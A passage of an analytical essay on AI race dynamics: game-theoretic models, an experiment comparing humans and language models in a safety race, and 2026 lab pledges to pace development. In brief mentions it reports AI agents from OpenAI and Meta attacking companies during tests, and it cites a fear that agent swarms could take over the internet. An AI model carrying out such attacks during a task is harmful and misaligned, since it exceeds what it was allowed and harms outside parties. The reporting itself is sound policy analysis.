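Participants in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han played a version of this race. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) later gave the same game to language models and compared the results.

The values of *b*, *c* and *s* were the same as in the worked example. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after every round, for an average of nine. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100. Only players who won or tied could lose everything. A player who had been unsafe in every round faced a 10, 60 or 90 per cent risk of this, and a player who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk.

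If each player had to be either always safe or always unsafe, two safe players would each expect a payoff of 59, and a safe player facing an unsafe one would expect 5.4. The game would be a Deadlock at a risk of 10 per cent, an assurance game with a trust threshold of 68 per cent at a risk of 60 per cent, and an assurance game with a threshold of 3 per cent at a risk of 90 per cent. An evolutionary model that also allowed for players who copy each other predicted unsafe choices 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time at these three levels of risk.

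People instead often chose the unsafe option at every level of risk, and the planned comparison between the 60 and 90 per cent conditions found no clear difference. Part of the reason may be that players can gain from an occasional unsafe choice. In a nine-round race against someone who is always safe, a player who is unsafe just once has only a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, even in the riskiest condition, and otherwise wins the whole prize. The average payoff is about 99, compared with 59 for staying safe.

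Pham and colleagues compared 340 human players with 420 runs by seven language models, measuring the average share of unsafe choices over the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. People varied much more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues found eleven patterns when they grouped similar sequences of play, and all eleven occurred among the humans. Every run by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of only two patterns, each of which began with both players being safe. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but more than half of its runs fitted none of the patterns.

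The human participants' scores on a test of willingness to take risks, taken before the race, had almost no relation to how often they made unsafe choices. But telling a language model to be risk-seeking rather than cautious raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A simulated race between AI companies could therefore reflect little more than how the prompt described the companies.

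It is also uncertain how well such models follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. They called their findings exploratory.

### Pacing and racing in "Cooperating Against Catastrophe"

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Later that month, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when profit-seeking firms would slow down without being forced to.

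In the model, two firms can each change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. "Pacing" means advancing at the same speed as safety, which carries no risk.

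The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster at which racing would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual risk, which may rise. Fudenberg and Koh proved that the effective hazard has two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | What firms that respond to each other's current position can sustain | Closest game |
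|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only | Deadlock |
| 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing | Assurance game |
| Above 1 | Pacing only | None, since racing is no longer stable |

In one of their examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. For two firms that start level, pacing forever is worth 0.40 times their initial rate of profit, and racing forever is worth 0.345. But a firm with a small lead does slightly worse if it slows down for a rival that will always race. Letting the rival catch up and then racing again is worth 0.340 to the leader, compared with 0.345 for racing from the start. Each firm would therefore rather pace, but only if the other does too.

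The middle range is (1 − *g*)β wide, so it disappears if a rival's progress does a firm no harm. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, which fall to 0.1 and 0.2 if *g* rises to 0.9. With a constant hazard of 0.3, firms that previously could only race can then sustain pacing, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Unlike the evolutionary model, this one has no range that resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm sees its rival's capability immediately and can respond, so a firm that starts racing cannot count on its rival to keep pacing. Fudenberg and Koh also considered a fixed lag between building a system and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. But with this lag, a firm can secretly build a lead that lasts even after the rival finds out and starts racing.

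With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other values as before, their formula makes secret racing worth 0.382 when the lag is 0.3 units of time and 0.410 when it is 1. Pacing is worth 0.40, so firms can sustain it at the shorter lag but not at the longer one. If the lag exceeds about 0.61, each firm would race even if it were certain that its rival would pace, although both would be better off if both paced. Above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing however long the lag is.

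Fudenberg and Koh do not estimate the hazard for real companies, and in their model both firms know it. A firm that thought the danger was small would race in conditions where a more worried firm would pace. The firms in the model care only about lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that concern for the wider damage would make pacing easier to sustain. They suggest that firms could gain by letting an outside evaluator, such as the AI testing organization METR, work inside the companies and report on their progress before deployment. This would shorten the lag and so reduce what either firm could gain by racing in secret.

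## What the framing assumed about the labs, and how that has held up

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms slow down only to protect their own profits. Several researchers writing about AI races between 2014 and 2020 thought at least some developers had better motives. Their version of the assurance game assumes that a lab would rather have every lab act safely than gain a lead by acting unsafely itself. In its simplest form, it also assumes that there are few labs, that each acts as one decision-maker, and that they agree on the size of the risk. It further assumes that safety work is either adequate or not, and that rivals can see which. The main texts treat these points differently.

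| Text | Joint safety or an unsafe lead | Estimates of the risk | Safety work | Number of developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues (2013) | A trailing team may prefer the unsafe lead | Shared | A matter of degree | Any |
| Bostrom (2016) | Among enough developers, one will probably go ahead | Developers may deceive themselves | Adequate or not | Rises with openness |
| Askell and colleagues (2019) | Many companies would prefer less risk | May differ | Adequate or not | Two in the payoff table |
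| Han and colleagues (2019, 2020) | Depends on the risk to the developer | Shared | Safe or unsafe in each round | Two, then more |

### Joint safety or an unsafe lead

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* contains the plainest statement of the first assumption. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, argued that responsible development can be seen as a collective action problem if companies would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society, "as we believe many do". (Zwetsloot and Dafoe thanked OpenAI for supporting their article on structural risk.)

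A footnote gives some support for the belief. Companies were setting up safety and ethics teams, joining voluntary efforts to write principles, and sometimes calling for regulation. Microsoft, for example, had asked for a law requiring companies to invest in safeguards against the misuse of facial recognition.

This suggests that companies ranked *a* (mutual care) above *d* (mutual haste), as players in both games do. It does not show that they ranked *a* above *c*, because a company can sincerely want the whole industry to take less risk and still exploit careful rivals. The clearest statement of assurance preferences in these texts is Robert Work's remark about autonomous weapons, which described a state rather than a company.

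A 2024 survey of alignment challenges repeated the belief about companies and cited the OpenAI paper for it. Askell and colleagues had offered it only as a belief, so the citation adds no evidence.

Askell and colleagues mostly treated companies as if they cared only about profit, an assumption they found implausible but useful as a worst case. Companies consist of people who care what their products do, as employees at technology firms had already shown. Motives other than profit would therefore generally make companies more careful, and rarely less. They also warned that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling.

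But motives other than profit can also favour haste. Musk feared a DeepMind victory, and Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that failing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone with these concerns might accept more danger than an owner who wanted only a steady profit, so the profit-seeking company is not always the worst case.

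Bostrom expected at least one exception among a large enough group of developers. The word "many" in the OpenAI paper leaves room for one.

### Is an unsafe lead worth having?

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace questioned whether racing is rational even for a selfish developer. She contrasted an ordinary arms race, where the better-armed side gains, with a race in which nobody gains by coming first because the finish kills everyone.

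Most cases lie between the two, and an example shows where the game changes. Suppose a lab values its own safe win at 10, a rival's safe win at −10, a disaster at −90, and both labs holding back at 0. The chance of disaster is the same whoever builds the AI. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first.

| Chance of disaster | Both hold back (*a*) | Hold back alone (*b*) | Build alone (*c*) | Both build (*d*) | Game |
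|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | −14 | 5 | −4.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 0 | −26 | −10 | −18 | Assurance game |

At a 20 per cent risk, building alone is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10, so the lab would prefer that nobody built. It would still rather build than let its rival build alone, and its trust threshold is 8/18, or 44 per cent. The game changes at a risk of 10 per cent because disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good. If disaster were 99 times as bad, the game would change at 1 per cent.

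That boundary does not depend on how bad it is to lose to a rival. A greater fear of losing lowers *b* and so raises the trust threshold, but it does not affect the choice between building alone and having nobody build. So even if a rival's victory would be terrible, that alone does not make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

The weakest assumption here is that a second racer adds no danger. In the 20 per cent example, if both labs built and competition pushed the risk above about 29 per cent, *d* would fall below *b*. A lab would then do better by holding back even if it were certain that its rival would build. This supports Grace's doubt that joining a race makes sense just because others are racing. But as in the evolutionary models, the result depends on how much of the harm the lab counts as its own loss.

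In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet, because it can encourage corner-cutting and make it harder for competitors to talk to one another. They recommended presenting AI as a shared opportunity instead. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that little good evidence supported the popular picture of the United States and China racing each other to superintelligence.

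Their warning is especially relevant if developers have assurance preferences. A developer who is told that a rival is determined to win will think the rival less likely to be careful, and may rush when it would otherwise have held back. In a prisoner's dilemma, the developer would have rushed anyway. Race rhetoric can also change the game, because a developer who comes to see victory as all-important puts a higher value on *c*. Writers who describe AI development as an assurance game run some of this risk too, since they still tell developers that their rivals might defect.

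### What the labs did in 2026

A lab's conduct is informative only alongside what the lab expected of its rivals. The table leaves out Deadlock.

| The lab expects its rivals to be | If it is careful, the likely games are | If it is hasty, the likely games are |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | Assurance game, or care pays regardless | Prisoner's dilemma or Chicken |
| Hasty | Chicken, or care pays regardless | Assurance game or prisoner's dilemma |

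Most of the corner-cutting that outsiders can observe belongs in the bottom right of the table, so we can't use it to tell which of the two main games the labs are playing. Behaviour in the top row would be more informative, but we can learn little from a lab's behaviour about how it ranks *a* and *c* unless the lab is confident that its rivals are careful.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge had committed Anthropic to being careful even if its rivals were not. The new policy fits a company that prefers *d* to *b*, as players do in both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma. The change does not show what Anthropic would do if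 its rivals were certain to stop too.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, made a similar point about the whole industry. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped create common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Common knowledge means that everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. Common knowledge would help most if the labs were already willing to slow down together.

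On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps. The first was for each company to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and Anthropic committed to it alone. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third was to seek coordination with authoritarian governments. He thought a coordinated slowdown would let developers take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage.

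*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked Amodei's essay to his own proposal for an industry standards body that could eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

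These endorsements are weak evidence of assurance game preferences, because a company with prisoner's dilemma preferences would also want its rivals to slow down and would have reason to say so. Admitting evaluators is stronger evidence, because they might find something embarrassing. Altman also said it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to sell shares to the public that year, given the concerns about safety. But his finance chief had told staff a month earlier that a listing could come as early as 2027, so it is unclear how much he gave up.

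Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed with the others. He wrote that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at the pace safe training requires, and that it can act on its own (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months without asking other labs to wait. Zuckerberg expected users to avoid agents that did not follow their instructions, and companies to face liability for harm (Mathur, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, 2026).

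If Zuckerberg is right, a lab benefits from being careful whatever its rivals do, and there is no assurance problem to solve. Meta did delay Muse without a promise from its competitors, but this shows only that it preferred this delay to an earlier release. It might choose differently if the delay were longer or the potential reward larger. Zuckerberg also took a much more competitive view of relations between countries. In an August essay quoted in Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*, he wrote that any policy slowing American releases, even by a month, could seriously damage US leadership.

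Companies kept releasing products after the September statements. Anthropic made a cheaper model generally available on 7 October, the day OpenAI began a worldwide rollout of its GPT-6 interface, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. These releases are poor evidence of bad faith, because Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He wanted companies to take enough time to make models safe, and he wanted outsiders to confirm that they had.

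On 30 November Amodei reported that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and Amodei said no security incident had caused it. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety work, and more than 100 others were due to follow.

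Anthropic also planned to try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones. Amodei suggested that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A company that would wait longer if its rivals had to do the same could be in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, since a law would remove both the fear of being overtaken and the temptation to overtake.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. A developer who accepts such losses sends a costly signal of the kind Kydd described, if the losses are real, but they are hard to measure. Parekh (2026) noted in *AI* that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not treat the delay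 as a serious setback.

The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that are not obvious. If he is right, an outsider who counted every cautious decision as a sacrifice would overestimate Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices.

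Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. He thought AI companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, even if Amodei's concern was genuine. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described reactions to Amodei's essay that ranged from seeing it as marketing before the share sale to considering pacing far too weak a response. Alberto chose to take Amodei's worries at face value.

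A self-interested lab can still have assurance preferences, because the payoffs include profit. A slowdown that keeps the labs in their current order is worth more to the leader than to the others, so the leader is more likely to rank it first. A trailing lab may therefore not share Anthropic's preferences, and Anthropic's own preferences could change if it fell behind.

### Different estimates of the same risk

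Labs that want the same things can still have different preferences about whether to build if they disagree about the risk. In the earlier example, a lab that puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent has assurance preferences, while one that puts it at 5 per cent has prisoner's dilemma preferences and would build even if reassured that its rival would hold back. If the first lab knows the second's estimate, it expects the second to build and so builds too, although it would prefer that both held back.

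Askell and colleagues recognised this problem. They wrote that less cautious companies may see less downside in exploiting others' restraint. More cautious companies then expect to be exploited more often and to suffer more harm from it. They also warned that experts might disagree about whether a particular system was safe, because nobody could yet measure such risks well.

Labs may also believe they are safer than their rivals. Suppose each thinks its own AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 20 per cent chance. Each then values building alone at 5, joint restraint at 0, a race at −10.5 and holding back alone at −26. That is a prisoner's dilemma, although both labs think a 20 per cent risk is unacceptable. Bostrom's warning that most groups will see themselves as exceptionally safety-oriented is therefore relevant to whether labs face an assurance game or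 a prisoner's dilemma.

Shared evidence could bring the estimates together. Business Standard reported that rival executives agreed in September partly because the available evidence had shifted from predictions about future systems to incidents involving existing ones. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if this had happened to it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet.

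Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, drew a different conclusion from the same summer. He argued that safety was an engineering problem and that people could control systems they had built, ETV Bharat reported. He saw less need for new regulation or a slowdown, and Zuckerberg agreed. Yet one of Meta's models, Muse Spark 1.1, had attacked a real company in early August during an outside evaluation, according to Punto Informatico. Executives can therefore accept that incidents happened and still disagree about how much risk remains.

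### A lab as one decision-maker

The race models and the OpenAI paper treat a lab as one player with one set of preferences. Askell and colleagues noted that poor corporate governance can lead to bad decisions about risk, but their payoff table does not represent disagreement inside a company.

People at the same lab can take different public positions on safety. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist for AI, signed the July letter, and two months later Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. The two positions do not strictly conflict, since the letter asked only for the ability to slow down, but they would give a rival different impressions of what Meta might do. Two Anthropic employees, Jacob Coxon and Jon Benton, resigned around September and publicly criticised how AI companies were handling safety, although their chief executive was among the strongest advocates of caution.

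The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that even those who signed the letter disagreed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the new tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis.

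If people within a lab have different preferences, its rivals have to estimate whose will prevail when the lab makes a decision. Even a sincere promise from a chief executive may not be enough to reassure them, because the board may replace the executive, investors may object, or a government may intervene. Jervis made the same point about states, whose governments cannot bind their successors. Anthropic's share sale in November gave it a new group of owners, and other labs would have to guess their views on delay.

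Disagreement inside a lab can also make it more careful. Amodei says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the two-lab game, losing good staff lowers a hasty lab's *c*, so competition for staff could help turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Thezvi found the mechanism attractive but worried that candidates might praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about how much the practice matters.

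### Degrees of safety

Askell and colleagues admitted that they simplified by assuming that a lab is either careful or not, and that its rivals can see which. The Oxford race model allows for degrees of safety.

Cooperation can be easier when labs are able to cooperate partially. Two labs that do not trust each other enough to wait three months can each wait two weeks and see whether the other keeps its word, which is the step-by-step approach Jervis recommended. But partial cooperation also makes small breaches tempting, as in the evolutionary race game.

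In 2026 the labs also had different standards for care. Anthropic's Amodei proposed waiting periods and limits linked to progress in safety. Zuckerberg said Meta had committed to using most of its computing power to serve people instead of racing towards AI that improves itself, and suggested other labs could do the same. A company could follow either standard without following the other. The labs therefore did not meet Dafoe's condition that the parties agree on what compliance means.

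### What labs learn about one another

Two of the texts appear to disagree about openness. In the Oxford race model, information about capabilities can raise the risk, because a leader that sees a close rival takes fewer precautions. Askell and colleagues wrote that a company can build trust by sharing information about its intentions and actions.

The two results are compatible because the Oxford result concerns learning a rival's position in the race, while the OpenAI result concerns learning its intentions. Teams in the Oxford model already know one another's preferences, and the OpenAI payoff table doesn't include race positions, so neither company can discover that the other is close behind. A real lab usually learns about a rival's intentions and position at the same time.

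The effects can then work against each other. Suppose a lab thinks its rival is 40 per cent likely to be careful, and will be careful itself only if that likelihood is at least 50 per cent. An evaluator's report on the rival's safety work raises the lab's estimate to 70 per cent, which would be enough for it to be careful. But if the report also shows that the race is very close, the gain from a small advantage may raise the lab's threshold to 75 per cent. The lab would then rush, even though it trusts its rival more than before.

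That may be a reason for evaluators to report on safety work but not on capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh's argument for reporting progress before deployment is a reason to report on capabilities too. Which effect is stronger depends on whether a lab is more tempted by a close race or by the chance to build a hidden lead.

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Under his proposal, they would check safety practices, report incidents, and examine how companies train their models as well as the finished products. By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. They can establish what a company is doing more reliably than they can predict what it would do if it had a chance to win, since a company may follow every rule while it has little temptation to break them.

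### How many labs have to agree

The payoff table in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* has only two companies, and Askell and colleagues left the effect of larger numbers to future research. They also noted that AI development might be a perpetual race to stay ahead. Research on such races suggests that they tend to produce one entrenched leader, which has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows. On that view, a race might become safer as it became less competitive, though one company would then hold a great deal of power.

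Observers in 2026 disagreed about how many companies mattered. Alberto thought in September that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. A month later, Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argued that Meta's arrival had ended any hope of pacing the frontier, since in game theory a coordinated effort fails if one party does not comply. InfoCom reported that Amodei welcomed voluntary commitments but also said that a single company backing out of them would be enough to put the public at risk.

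This is the requirement in Sen's assurance problem that everyone cooperate. In the earlier example, three rivals were each 90 per cent likely to hold back, so the chance that all three would was 73 per cent. Adding a fourth that is only 30 per cent likely to hold back cuts the chance that all will to about 22 per cent, so a lab with a threshold of one half would rush.

Forlini's argument is too strong if it equates Meta's refusal to coordinate with a refusal to be careful. A company that delays its own models for safety may do much of what a pact would require. But its rivals would still have to judge whether it would keep doing so when a delay threatened its position, and an informal habit gives them less evidence of that than an agreement with evaluators.

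Some critics wanted to rely less on the companies' choices. After Amodei published his November proposal, Representative Greg Casar called for a law banning AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. AI safety experts quoted in the article argued that Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Amodei himself wanted mandatory rules, including a power to block training when capabilities outpaced safeguards. Either kind of rule, if enforceable, would change the payoffs for every company it covered, including any that did not want joint safety.

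Foreign developers would remain outside it. Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wanted to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which he thought would preserve the American lead and give US companies room to be more careful. Alberto reported that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described his call for a slowdown as an attempt to curb China's AI development. With a large lead, American labs would not have to trust their Chinese rivals, as in Bostrom's account of openness. Export controls might secure that lead, but they might also give Chinese developers less reason to believe that American restraint was meant to benefit everyone.
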